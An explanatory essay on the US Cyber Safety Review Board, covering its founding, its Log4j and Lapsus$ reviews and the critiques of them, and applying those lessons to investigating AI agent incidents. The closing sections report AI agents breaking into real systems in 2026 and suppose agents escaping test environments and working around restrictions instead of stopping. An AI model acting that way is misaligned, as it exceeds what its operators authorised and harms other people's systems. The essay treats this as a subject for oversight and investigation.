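# The Cyber Safety Review Board and what it teaches about investigating AI agent incidents

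## How the board was set up, 2021 to 2022

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was a United States government panel that studied major cyber incidents and recommended ways to prevent future ones. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members, including federal officials and security experts from outside government. The board finished three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking groups, and a break-in at Microsoft. It was partway through a fourth when the department dismissed its members in January 2025.

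### What a review board is for

An incident review board investigates why a serious failure happened and how others can avoid a similar one. A standing board has its members, staff and rules in place before an incident, while a one-off investigation is set up afterwards on terms agreed for that case. Review boards usually run no-fault reviews, which look for causes and leave legal blame to the courts.

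Plenty of people already investigate computer break-ins, mostly for other purposes. Police and prosecutors want to convict someone, and what they learn about an intruder's movements may become public only years later, in an indictment written to help secure a conviction. If a company exposes its customers' data by misconfiguring a storage system, which is fairly common, there may be no crime to investigate. Regulators bring enforcement cases over whether a firm broke the rules. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), an account of a Harvard workshop, relays a few stories of regulators who investigated thoroughly and changed their rules as a result. Such cases seemed rare, though, and the regulators did not share the results widely. A regulator is also badly placed to ask whether its own rules contributed to the incident.

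A company that investigates its own break-in also wants to get the intruder out and the business running again. It expects lawsuits too, so it often hires investigators through a law firm, hoping that legal privilege will keep their findings out of court. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) describes a further conflict, which is that the hired investigators have the interests of past and present clients to consider.

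Even a very good in-house investigation has limits. In 2020 the security firm FireEye investigated a failed attempt to add a login device. More than 100 employees worked on the case for weeks and uncovered an espionage campaign that had broken into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies through software made by SolarWinds. Knake and colleagues credited FireEye with the discovery but noted that it had not explained why its own security tools failed to detect the intruders.

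One of the workshop's organizers drew up a rough comparison of the different kinds of inquiry. The ratings are a judgement and not a measurement. Some of them are:

| Inquiry | Company's control over it | Depth and cost | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company post-mortem | High | Low | Facts or fault, depending on the company |
| Court case | Low | Very high | Fault |
| Air accident investigation | Very low | High | Learning and sharing |
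| 9/11 Commission (a one-off) | Very low | High | Learning and sharing |

### The air-accident model

People who wanted a review board for cyber incidents usually pointed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It handles about 1,200 aviation cases and about 60 others a year, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The NTSB has explained that it sits outside the Department of Transportation because it often has to examine what part that department's agencies played in an accident.

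At the NTSB, full-time investigators do the work, and a senior career investigator leads each inquiry. The President appoints the agency's five board members, who adopt the final report. The agency stresses in its *Media Resources* that board members are not investigators and do not lead the inquiry. About a month after an accident, the agency publishes a preliminary report containing only facts. Later it opens a public file of interview transcripts, lab reports and other evidence. The final report, with the probable cause and any recommendations, generally takes 12 to 24 months. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts, but the agency does the analysis alone. If anyone refuses to hand over evidence, it can issue a subpoena, which a court will enforce.

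The no-blame principle is part of federal regulations. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, these inquiries have "no adverse parties" and do not set out to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The agency also cannot order changes. Christopher Hart, then its chairman, described it in a presentation as "not a regulator, can only recommend". Its staff do follow up with recipients to see whether they adopt its recommendations.

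### The Belfer workshop on a "cyber NTSB"

The first recorded call for a similar body in computing came from the National Research Council in 1991. Others repeated it for thirty years without much result, until the SolarWinds campaign revived interest in the idea. In the spring of 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center held a four-month online workshop with more than 70 experts to work out what a "cyber NTSB" would involve. Biden's order came out as the workshop was ending, so the last sessions turned to the new board. The workshop report was published that November with a warning that it was not a consensus of the participants, which the Belfer Center repeated on its *Learning from Cyber Incidents* web page.

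The participants identified eight assumptions behind the proposal. Several amount to the claim that nobody who now investigates incidents will do this job. For two decades, for example, people had hoped that insurers would study claims and teach their customers how to avoid the next loss, but insurers had not done so. It costs more to find out why a breach occurred than to find out whether the policy covers it.

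The participants disagreed about another assumption, that nobody really knows why major incidents happen. Senior people from the technology industry said they knew both the causes and the remedies. Someone asked why, in that case, there were so many different security standards. Another participant brought up a peer-reviewed paper on the root causes of five well-known breaches, meaning the underlying failures without which the breaches would not have happened. A third, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the five, said that the paper was wrong and the real facts were not public. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that published explanations of famous breaches may be less reliable than they look.

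Knake and colleagues thought it was a mistake to look for a single root cause. Air-accident investigators look for several contributing factors, since a well-designed system rarely fails for only one reason. They also ask why a person made an error, whereas a company might stop at naming the engineer who made it. The same approach applies to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation staff file about 100,000 confidential near-miss reports a year with a separate programme, and people talk about near misses more freely than about accidents because there is less to sue over.

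The workshop report's main warning to the new board was that companies were "unlikely to fully cooperate under a voluntary regime". It said SolarWinds might be an exception because it was so prominent, but that reviews of other incidents would be nearly impossible unless companies were compelled to cooperate. The report therefore advised the board to focus its first review on the federal government's own failures, since the President can order agencies to cooperate. It also advised hiring a dedicated team, because board members should not have to carry out reviews themselves. A deep investigation of one company's network might need a dozen forensics experts for several months.

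This forecast was too pessimistic in at least one respect. People from about 100 companies and other organizations gave the board information for its first two reviews, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that supported the board. But agreeing to talk falls well short of full cooperation, and the two reviews were a weak test of the forecast because neither centred on a single company with a great deal to lose.

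### Cyberattacks are not plane crashes

Hart, by then a former NTSB chairman, doubted how far the analogy applied. Almost all of his agency's cases involved inadvertent error, he said at a Black Hat security conference session that SC Magazine covered about three months after the order. Investigators and airlines work together easily because nobody wants a plane to crash. "Can we say that in cyber?" he asked. After a cyberattack, someone has to catch the culprit. The NTSB relies on openness to keep the public's confidence, while a criminal case usually requires secrecy, and Hart knew of no agency that did both. Scott Shackelford, an Indiana University professor who favoured the new board, conceded that a cyberattack is much easier to hide than an air disaster.

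The workshop had argued over the same difficulty. An attacker can delete evidence, and can read the published report and change tactics. It is also hard to say whether a missing defence would have stopped an intruder, who might have tried another way in. Knake and colleagues replied that most attackers are less clever than this implies, and that many still exploit published flaws that already have a fix. An intruder will quickly discover that a company's network has no internal barriers, so a board gives little away by mentioning it. Anything too sensitive to publish could go into a classified appendix.

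That seems a fair answer about publication, but it does less to address Hart's other worry. When NTSB investigators suspect a crime, the police or the FBI take over, so the NTSB model offered little guidance for the kind of case the new board would mostly face. Still, it is worth finding out why a defence failed, even when someone broke it deliberately.

### What the order provided

The board's founding text is section 5 of Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed on May 12, 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). It reserved seats for the Defense and Justice Departments, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to choose the other members from suitable cybersecurity and software suppliers, and to name a chair and a deputy every two years, one from government and one from industry. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Signs Executive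 Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), described the two as co-chairs.

The Secretary delegated the power of appointment to the director of CISA, who used it in coordination with Robert Silvers, the department's under secretary for policy. Silvers also chaired the board, with Heather Adkins of Google as his deputy, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, so the chair had a part in choosing his colleagues. The private members served in a personal capacity as part-time government employees, and members had to recuse themselves from any case in which they had an interest.

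Only the President, the Secretary or the director of CISA could choose which incidents the board reviewed. They were supposed to weigh how severe an incident was, whether it was likely to yield new lessons, and whether others had already analysed it at length in public.

The order limited the board to "significant cyber incidents", a term from the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, systems or the information on them. An exploitable vulnerability can count. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An event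 can meet both definitions even if there was no attacker and nobody intended it.

This threshold is broad, but meeting it did not by itself require the board to convene. The Secretary had to convene the board only if the President directed it or if an incident also led to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that coordinates the response of several agencies. Otherwise, the Secretary could choose whether to convene it. A coordination group forms when senior national security officials direct it, when at least two agencies ask for it, or when an incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic.

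The first assignment shows how much discretion this left. The policy researcher Trey Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the order set up the board in response to SolarWinds. Section 5 of the order made that campaign the board's first case, with recommendations due 90 days after the board was established. An NTSB report takes at least four times as long. The White House and Homeland Security then decided that Log4j was a more important use of the board, and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

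After each review, the board sent its advice to the Secretary, who had to pass it to the President through the national security adviser. Section 5 does not require anyone to publish the reports or respond to the recommendations, although the board did publish its reviews.

The order also provided no investigators. It left the board to propose its budget, its criteria for choosing cases and even its own "mission, scope, and responsibilities" after its first review. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on voluntary cooperation.

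The board also had no statute of its own. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) cites only the executive order and a section of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that lets the Secretary set up advisory committees. Because the subject matter is sensitive, the charter also exempts the board from the law that normally requires such committees to meet in public. Under the order, the Secretary could renew the board every two years or let it lapse, unless the President directed otherwise. The department sought a firmer legal basis for the board in a draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not enact it.

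### AI agent incidents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account to pursue a task over many steps. An AI agent incident occurs when an agent, during ordinary use or a test, takes actions that its operators did not authorize and that harm, or could have harmed, other people or their computers and data. The comparison with the board arose in 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems. The companies that had built the agents ran most of the inquiries themselves or agreed on the terms under which outsiders ran them.

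## The Log4j review, 2022

### Log4j instead of SolarWinds

Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, assigned the board to review Log4j instead of SolarWinds. Silvers, the chair, explained the switch to reporters in August 2022 by saying that Log4j "was fresh" and had an extremely wide impact. Higgins (2022), in *Cyber Safety Review Board faces blowback for prioritizing Log4j over SolarWinds*, reported that remark alongside complaints that the government was shielding companies from damaging exposure. In July 2024 Silvers also told the news organization ProPublica that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that he wanted cases with more left to learn.

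The second explanation fits the official criteria for choosing cases, but the existing studies of the SolarWinds attack had a large gap. The intruders exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and ProPublica reported that Microsoft had long known about the flaw without fixing it. No government reviewers examined Microsoft's part in the attack or interviewed the whistleblower who later described it.

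Senator Ron Wyden feared that the board avoided SolarWinds because a review would have had to document serious negligence by the government. His suspicion is plausible but unconfirmed. He also thought that proper oversight might have prevented the 2023 break-in at Microsoft, but Homeland Security replied that the two incidents were quite different. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, Tarah Wheeler, one of the organizers of the Harvard workshop, called the Log4j report "clear and helpful" but wanted the board to study events that had done more damage.

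Officially, the board has met its duty to review SolarWinds. When it released its Log4j report, Silvers told reporters that "we have fully complied with the executive order", and his deputy, Heather Adkins, pointed to parallels between the two events, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Safety Review Board Closes the Book on SolarWinds* (2022). A draft audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the board had not done the review and recommended that it do so. Homeland Security objected that the Log4j report's references to SolarWinds, together with earlier research, had met the order's "intent". GAO relented, and its *Cybersecurity* (2024) rates the requirement "fully implemented".

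This was a generous reading, because GAO accepted two documents in place of the missing report. One was a National Security Council review that is not public and that GAO had not seen. The other was the Log4j report, which compares the two events in about ten footnotes. Its main text mentions SolarWinds once, in a line about attacks on a different SolarWinds product.

### How the flaw worked

Most programs keep a log, a record of what they do and what goes wrong. Log4j is a free component that keeps logs for Java programs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and other developers have built it into thousands of programs.

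The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the vulnerability to July 2013, when someone in the open-source community submitted code for a new feature. The Log4j team accepted it. The feature made Log4j follow certain instructions in the text it was recording and look up data elsewhere, even on another computer, without checking whether that computer was safe. An attacker who got one line of text into a log, for example by typing it into a form on a website, could make Log4j fetch and run the attacker's code. The attack needed no password and no mistake by a user, and the US government's vulnerability database scored the vulnerability 10.0, the maximum.

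Researchers had demonstrated attacks through the same Java lookup function at a security conference in 2016. But nobody reported the problem in Log4j until November 24, 2021, when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description and a working demonstration. Apache's developers wrote the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, so their code changes were visible from November 29. They published a trial version with the fix on December 6. On December 9, BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted on the social network WeChat a partly redacted screenshot of an attack. Apache released the fix the next day, earlier than it had planned, but attacks had already begun.

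The board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw by studying the trial version. BoundaryX did not answer the board's questions, so this remains a hypothesis. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j. A company that followed every announcement would have upgraded four times before the new year.

### How the board investigated

The board first met on February 25, 2022, and dated its report July 11, 136 days later. The order had allowed 90 days. In a self-assessment that the order also required, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) concluded that it could not do the work in that time and proposed a target of 120 days for later reviews. Even with the extra time, the board did not reach makers of medical devices or home networking equipment.

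The board drew its evidence from interviews, written requests for information, published material and some intelligence assessments. Silvers and Adkins wrote that, unlike transport investigators, they had "no crash site or damaged vehicle to inspect". The board therefore studied how people write, choose and repair software, and relied on others' observations for technical facts. For example, a single technology company reported the earliest known use of the flaw, which occurred on December 1, and thought it looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board compared this report with classified and industry data and found no confirmed attacks before December 9. US intelligence agencies told the board that their analysis did not contradict its account.

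Participation was voluntary. The board said it had engaged with nearly 80 organizations and individuals. Its published list has 78 entries, more than a third of them federal agencies, and marks nine as having declined or not responded, so the "nearly 80" seems to include some who told the board nothing. The nine included Apple; VMware, a software company whose products attackers were targeting through Log4j; and Palo Alto Networks, which employed one of the board's members.

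Silvers told a security conference in August that the review had "proved the concept" of the board, SC Media reported. The board was more cautious in its October self-assessment. It called Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation because few of the organizations it approached were under investigation for their part in the event. It expected more trouble getting cooperation after an incident at a single company, and asked Congress for limited subpoena power.

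The board was also short of staff. Its charter provided for five full-time CISA employees, but CISA had not assigned them by October. The members, all senior executives or officials, covered the missing employees' work in their own time, which the Harvard workshop had advised against.

### The Chinese government's reply

In late December 2021, Chinese and Western media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company had been slow to tell the ministry about the flaw. The board wrote to the Chinese government to ask about this and the Log4j event in general. On July 7, 2022, four days before the report's date, an attaché from the Chinese embassy gave the board a spoken statement on the ministry's behalf and refused follow-up questions.

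According to the statement, Alibaba had reported the flaw to the ministry on December 13, and its work was "worthy of recognition". The attaché did not mention any sanction, so the board could not establish whether Alibaba had been sanctioned, or why.

The date still let the board check whether Alibaba had complied with a Chinese regulation that requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. Alibaba used Log4j in its products, and by the board's count it called the ministry 17 days after that deadline. The board's main concern was that the Chinese government could use the rule to learn how to break into other people's systems before anyone had a fix. The board also worried that punishing Alibaba would deter other researchers from warning software makers first. The first concern rests on the wording of the regulation and China's record of hacking.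 The board had found no evidence that Chinese state hackers, or anyone else's, used the Log4j flaw before it became public.

### What the board found

The board did not blame Apache. It concluded that a review by someone with the right experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the money for one. Apache's developers said automated testing would have missed the flaw. Even if someone had found it a few years earlier, the rest of the world would have faced the same clean-up.

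The clean-up was difficult mainly because organizations did not know where they were using Log4j. It was often part of a product that was itself inside another product, and Apache keeps no list of who uses Log4j. The organizations that coped best already had good inventories of their software and people ready to act. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, should have helped, but none of the groups the board asked had used one to find Log4j. One cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 years of work for one person.

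The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and called the low level of exploitation somewhat surprising. It acknowledged that the evidence was weak, because nobody keeps authoritative figures on such attacks, many organizations did not record them, and reporting is mostly voluntary. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to use the flaw, but it was hard to tell attackers from researchers scanning for vulnerable machines.

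Some outsiders thought that this finding might give false comfort. Thomas Pace, the head of a security firm, said in Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks* that undetected attacks may still have happened. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) supports his point. It describes a break-in at a federal agency through the Log4j flaw in an unpatched VMware server. CISA's responders worked on that case from mid-June to mid-July, so the board published its report while CISA, its host agency, was dealing with a Log4j intrusion. One case does not show that exploitation was widespread, and a federal agency is not necessarily critical infrastructure, but the case does show that "not aware of any" is weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

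The board's description of the flaw as "endemic" was better supported. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) noted that Cloudflare still ranked Log4j among attackers' top targets in 2023.

### The recommendations

The board made 19 recommendations in four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
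| Continuing risk from Log4j | 4 | Keep finding and upgrading old copies; report attacks; have regulators press companies to follow CISA's guidance |
| Existing good practice | 5 | Keep an accurate software inventory; write down how to handle a reported flaw |
| Better software | 5 | Teach developers security; fund open-source projects; improve software bills of materials |
| Longer-term investment | 5 | Consider requiring component lists from federal suppliers; study incentives, including legal liability |

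Eight of the first ten recommendations are aimed mainly at organizations or developers in general. They are sensible, but nobody in particular is responsible for carrying them out. The later ones name an agency more often, though in several the agency need only "explore" or "study" something.

The recommendation on regulators came from what the board learned about a Federal Trade Commission warning. In January 2022 the commission said it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw. Although its own review was no-fault, the board found that this threat of punishment had probably helped, based on anecdotal reports that it had prompted a good deal of repair work.

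In Recommendation 16, the board asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to work with CISA in setting up a group of officials and company experts. The group would spend six months deciding whether a Cyber Safety Reporting System, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting programme, was a sound idea. People could use the system to report dangerous flaws in important software without giving their names or risking punishment. It would be government-run but independent, and regulators could not use the reports. One worry was that a central collection of unrepaired flaws could itself be dangerous, and another was that people might not volunteer enough reports.

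The proposal was narrower than its model because the board was thinking mostly of flaws in code, not near misses. It is unclear whether a company that had narrowly avoided a break-in could have reported it under the proposal.

### What came of them

It is unclear whether the group on the reporting system ever met, and there is little public information about what happened to the other recommendations. Two federal measures matched the board's advice, but GAO lists both under duties from the 2021 executive order, so they were due regardless of the board. In September 2022 the White House budget office instructed agencies on buying securely developed software, and in March 2024 it and CISA issued a form on which suppliers vouch for their methods.

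In its *Year in Review*, the board listed effects that included Homeland Security's draft law to make it permanent and Australia's plan, announced in November 2023, for a similar board. These are signs that people liked the model, but they provide little evidence about whether software became safer.

Progress was also slow on the board's advice about its own operations. The board had asked for more staff and for set procedures for requesting information and handling classified material. In 2024 GAO found that CISA could not show it was acting on this advice. According to GAO's tracking page, by that November CISA had added the Office of the National Cyber Director as a standing member and was promising the rest by December. The page still listed the matter as open.

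### Reviewing a component that everyone uses

Because thousands of organizations faced the Log4j flaw in the same week, the board could compare them and ask why some coped better than others. Someone investigating a single company might well learn that it had no software inventory, but could not tell whether an inventory would have made much difference.

The board's comparison was informal. It did not draw a representative sample or publish a measure of who had responded well, and the organizations that chose to talk may have been better prepared than the rest. Still, its findings covered the shortage of money for volunteer developers, the missing list of users and the effects of Chinese disclosure law. No single company is responsible for any of these, so a company's own post-mortem would be unlikely to dwell on them.

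The approach works less well when the important question is what one company knew and why it did not act. Answering it requires internal emails, records of decisions and interviews with people who may have something to lose. The unanswered questions about Microsoft and SolarWinds were of this type.

Many businesses build AI agents on the same few models and tools. If one of those models or tools had a dangerous flaw, the Log4j review would be a reasonable guide to investigating it. The review would be much less help if a company's own agents escaped from a test environment, because most of the evidence would be in that company's files.

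## The Lapsus$ review, 2023, and the argument over which cases to take

### How the groups got in

For its second review, the board studied a set of hackers instead of a software flaw. Homeland Security announced the choice in December 2022 and published the report in August 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports on global extortion-focused Lapsus$ hacker group, provides list of recommendations*.

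Lapsus$ was a loose gang with eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, mainly in Britain and Brazil. From late 2021 it broke into large companies, stole data and source code, and boasted about it to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram, where it held polls on whom to attack next. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) found no evidence that a government was behind the gang. It is unclear how much money the attacks made. The FBI knew of no victim that had paid a ransom, but other experts told the board that some had. An attack on Brazil's health ministry reportedly wiped the country's database of COVID-19 vaccination records.

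The attackers mostly used ordinary methods, and researchers did not see them exploit any undisclosed software flaws. They phoned company help desks, posed as employees and talked staff into resetting passwords. They also bought stolen passwords from criminal dealers and bribed insiders. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for help from people inside phone companies.

Attackers often needed more than a password, because many companies use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message. Some attackers sent an employee repeated approval requests, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. Others used a fraud called SIM swapping, in which the attacker gets a phone company to move the employee's number to a SIM card the attacker holds, so the login codes arrive on the attacker's phone. The board heard of phone-shop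 workers who made these swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000.

The groups also reached their targets by attacking suppliers. In January 2022 attackers took over the computer of a customer-support contractor at an outsourcing firm, which gave them access to internal tools at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Their real targets were Okta's customers.

Rob Joyce, a member of the board, was struck by how cheap and familiar these techniques were. In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023), he noted that they had worked against some of the world's best-defended companies.

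### How the board investigated

Lapsus$ had apparently stopped by the time the review began. London police announced seven arrests in March 2022, and five days later the gang declared itself "back from vacation". The FBI last saw it active that September and thought the arrests had probably slowed it. A court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford was a member and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while breaking his bail conditions (Lanterman, 2023).

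Lapsus$ shared members and methods with other gangs, so security researchers had trouble telling the groups' attacks apart. The board therefore widened the review to include several similar groups and did not try to determine who had carried out each attack.

The board consulted nearly 40 organizations and individuals, about half as many as for its Log4j review, and used about 130 published sources. It chose which victims to approach based on what they had already disclosed. Several cooperated and others refused. In their opening message, Silvers and Adkins thanked more than 30 contributors besides the victims, so the board probably heard from fewer than ten victims directly. It named a victim only if the victim agreed or the attack was already public. Many footnotes therefore cite only a meeting with a "Targeted Organization", and readers cannot check what any one company told the board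 against other accounts.

### What it found and recommended

The main finding was that the common kinds of multi-factor authentication, especially codes sent by text message or phone call, are too weak for most organizations. Security experts already recognized this, as the report notes in a footnote. SIM swapping was also already known. The report mentions a 2007 case in South Africa and a 2019 FBI warning to companies.

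The board gave other reasons why such a well-known weakness had lasted so long. Stronger login methods can be awkward to use. Phone companies want customers to be able to replace a lost phone easily, and have to allow for people who have lost their identity papers or are dealing with domestic abuse. Jobs in phone shops tend to pay little and involve little vetting. Most contracts between companies and their outsourcing firms did not clearly divide responsibility for preventing and responding to attacks. Some companies hesitated to share what they knew about an attack because they feared lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity.

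Organizations that fought off the attackers or recovered quickly tended to have stronger logins, ways to spot suspicious activity early, and a response plan they had practised. Arranging a separate channel for the response team beforehand also helped, because Lapsus$ was known to join a victim's internal channels and listen in. Expensive security software on employees' computers did not stop attackers who had tricked the employees.

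The board made ten recommendations under four themes:

- **Logins:** Organizations should drop text and voice codes and move towards logins without passwords. The federal government should draw up a plan for the change.
- **Phone companies:** Carriers should check identity more strictly before moving a number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, and the Federal Trade Commission should press them to report SIM-swap fraud regularly and should enforce good practice.
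- **Suppliers:** Companies should write security requirements into their outsourcing contracts and include suppliers in their plans for an attack.
- **Crime:** Victims should work with the police, and Congress should explore paying for programmes that steer young people away from hacking. Britain and the Netherlands had such programmes, but the board found none in the United States.

### What came of the recommendations

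The clearest response came from the FCC. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the board had recommended action against SIM-swapping scams and "that is exactly what we do today". According to Herr's written Senate testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), she was referring to new requirements and guidance for phone companies. On December 11, 2023, the FCC also warned carriers about their duty to protect customers' accounts, and cited the board's report in the headline of its press release.

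This is better evidence of influence than anything that followed the Log4j report, because the FCC, which has power over the companies concerned, credited the board within about four months. The FCC might have acted anyway, since the fraud was an old problem. New rules also do not by themselves show that fewer people had their numbers hijacked.

Private companies' responses are harder to determine because companies seldom publish such changes. Herr wanted Congress to make the board track its own recommendations, as the NTSB does, and investigate why some were not adopted. He also suggested requiring two or three federal agencies to consider each report and explain their response.

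The board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* argues that attacks in September 2023 reinforced how timely the advice was. That seems fair, but attacks so soon after publication are weak evidence of whether the advice worked.

### The case against reviewing a threat group

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing about the board on January 17, 2024, and published the transcript as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The witnesses were Herr, who ran a cyber policy programme at the Atlantic Council, a think tank; John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies; and Tarah Wheeler, by then head of a security company. All three wanted the board to do well, though they disagreed on whether it should be able to compel evidence and who should sit on it. Each had doubts about its reviews so far, and Risky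 Biz News' *Congress considers making CSRB permanent and more independent and transparent* summed up their view of the reports as "superficial".

Herr thought the board wasted its main advantage when it studied attackers. Police, intelligence agencies and security firms already track hacking groups and their methods. Nobody else had the job of investigating why a particular complicated system had failed, without assigning blame, and publishing the findings regardless of their effect on business. In his written testimony, he used this point to answer the objection that cyberattacks are crimes and plane crashes usually are not. He argued that the board could leave the criminal to the police and investigate how the system's defenses had failed.

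In his written testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Miller (2024) questioned whether Lapsus$ fitted the board's remit. He argued that a gang is not intuitively a "significant cyber incident" and that, as far as his organization knew, none of the gang's attacks had led the government to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. He added that CISA and other agencies regularly publish reports on threat groups, and listed three from December 2023. He accepted that some of the Lapsus$ recommendations had proved valuable, and gave the FCC's warning as an example.

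The point about the definition is weaker than it looks, because the White House directive also covers "a group of related cyber incidents" that together do enough harm. The Lapsus$ attacks could plausibly count, though it is less clear that attacks by several different gangs were "related", especially as the board did not try to establish who was behind them.

The charge of duplication is harder to answer. Under the official criteria, existing public analysis made a case less suitable for review, and Silvers later defended not reviewing SolarWinds for much the same reason. Yet the board reviewed Lapsus$ even though it found about 130 published sources on the gang.

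Herr and Miller both wanted public criteria for choosing cases. Herr proposed eight, including how complex an incident was, how it related to earlier ones, and whether existing rules should have prevented it. He wanted each report to explain why the board had chosen the case, and thought the board should be able to tell Congress why it had turned a case down. Miller suggested criteria that included technical novelty, which would probably have counted against Lapsus$. One of his member companies proposed that a panel of federal agencies choose the cases and a more mixed body review them.

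### "We already knew that"

Wheeler complained that the reviews lacked depth. She told the senators that the first two had amounted to advice to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", and that her field already knew this. She wanted an account of where, at each step, an organization's procedures had gone wrong.

She drew a comparison with the 1935 airliner crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting. She said a report in the board's style might have found that the pilot flew into the ground and advised pilots not to do so again. She thought the useful part was the chain of earlier failures, such as poor weather information or too little fuel. Small businesses in particular get little from a list of good practices because they do not know which to adopt first.

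She offered Britain's response to WannaCry as a better model. WannaCry was malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017 and badly disrupted the National Health Service. According to Wheeler, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an "exemplary" report six months later that explained how to defend against the whole class of problem and covered the procedures that had left organizations exposed. The comparison is helpful because the immediate remedy for WannaCry was as dull as the board's advice. People had not installed a fix that already existed, and a report on such an attack is worth reading only if it explains why.

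The Lapsus$ report does slightly better by this test than Wheeler allowed. It gives real reasons why phone companies and outsourcing firms were easy to get through, but it doesn't follow any one break-in from start to finish. The Okta case, the obvious candidate, gets one short paragraph, and the report doesn't explain why a support contractor's computer could open a path to so many other companies.

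In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Wheeler said she had changed her mind about Log4j and now thought it was a good trial run, and that simple cases can build trust in a new institution. But she worried that the board seemed to pick only uncontroversial topics whose fixes everyone already understood.

### What a pattern can show

Silvers and Adkins had replied to this kind of criticism in the report itself. Lapsus$ was worth studying, they wrote, because its attacks gave the board a view of "systemic issues" that reached well beyond the gang. SIM swapping is the best example, because the company that loses its data cannot fix the weakness, which may lie in a phone shop it has never dealt with. As with Log4j, looking at many victims helped the board. It could see that phone companies were a common way in and direct advice to their regulator. That advice also had the clearest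 result.

Herr also saw value in comparing incidents. He pointed out that in the SolarWinds campaign, attackers had abused Microsoft's systems for managing logins, the same kind of technology the Lapsus$ report dealt with. He wanted the board to publish regular reports that drew together its past reviews. But he objected to organizing a review around attackers or broad trends, which he thought other bodies could study at least as well.

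The pattern has much the same limits as the Log4j comparison, because the board heard from a few willing victims and did not measure how often each defence worked. It seems safe to conclude that text-message codes are weak, since much other evidence agrees. The board's view of which companies were most resilient deserves more caution.

### One AI incident, one model or one behaviour

Wheeler and Herr both spoke about AI at the hearing. Wheeler, in answer to a question, described it as a tool that attackers and defenders use. Herr expected AI systems themselves to fail, sometimes catastrophically, and people to demand an explanation. The failures Herr described are closer to an AI agent incident.

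A board for AI agent incidents would face the same choice of subject. It could review one incident, one AI model everywhere it is used, or one behaviour that recurs across models, such as working around a restriction instead of stopping.

A review of one incident is most likely to produce the step-by-step account that Wheeler wanted. Investigators could ask what the agent's instructions were, why it had access to a particular system, and why nobody noticed sooner. But they could not easily tell whether the same thing was likely to happen elsewhere.

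Herr's objection to reviewing a threat group has much less force for a review of one AI model, even though the model, like the group, carried out the actions. Companies can't control the gangs that attack them, but a developer can test and change its model, so reviewing the model means studying a system that failed. Investigators might still blame the model too much when the real problem was a badly built test environment or a customer who gave the agent more access than it needed.

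A review of a recurring behaviour would be closest to the Lapsus$ report. It might uncover a weakness that several developers share, and companies might cooperate more readily if none of them was the sole subject. The board would need comparable agent records from rival companies. If only a few supplied them, it would again rely heavily on public accounts and might end up giving advice that companies already know, such as to isolate their test environments properly.

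The Lapsus$ review suggests that investigators should usually start with single incidents and compare them once there are several good accounts. The main exception is a weakness at a shared supplier. For example, if several AI developers used the same outside firm to build their test environments, investigators might treat the firm's mistake as a detail in one escape and recognize it as the common cause only after reviewing several.

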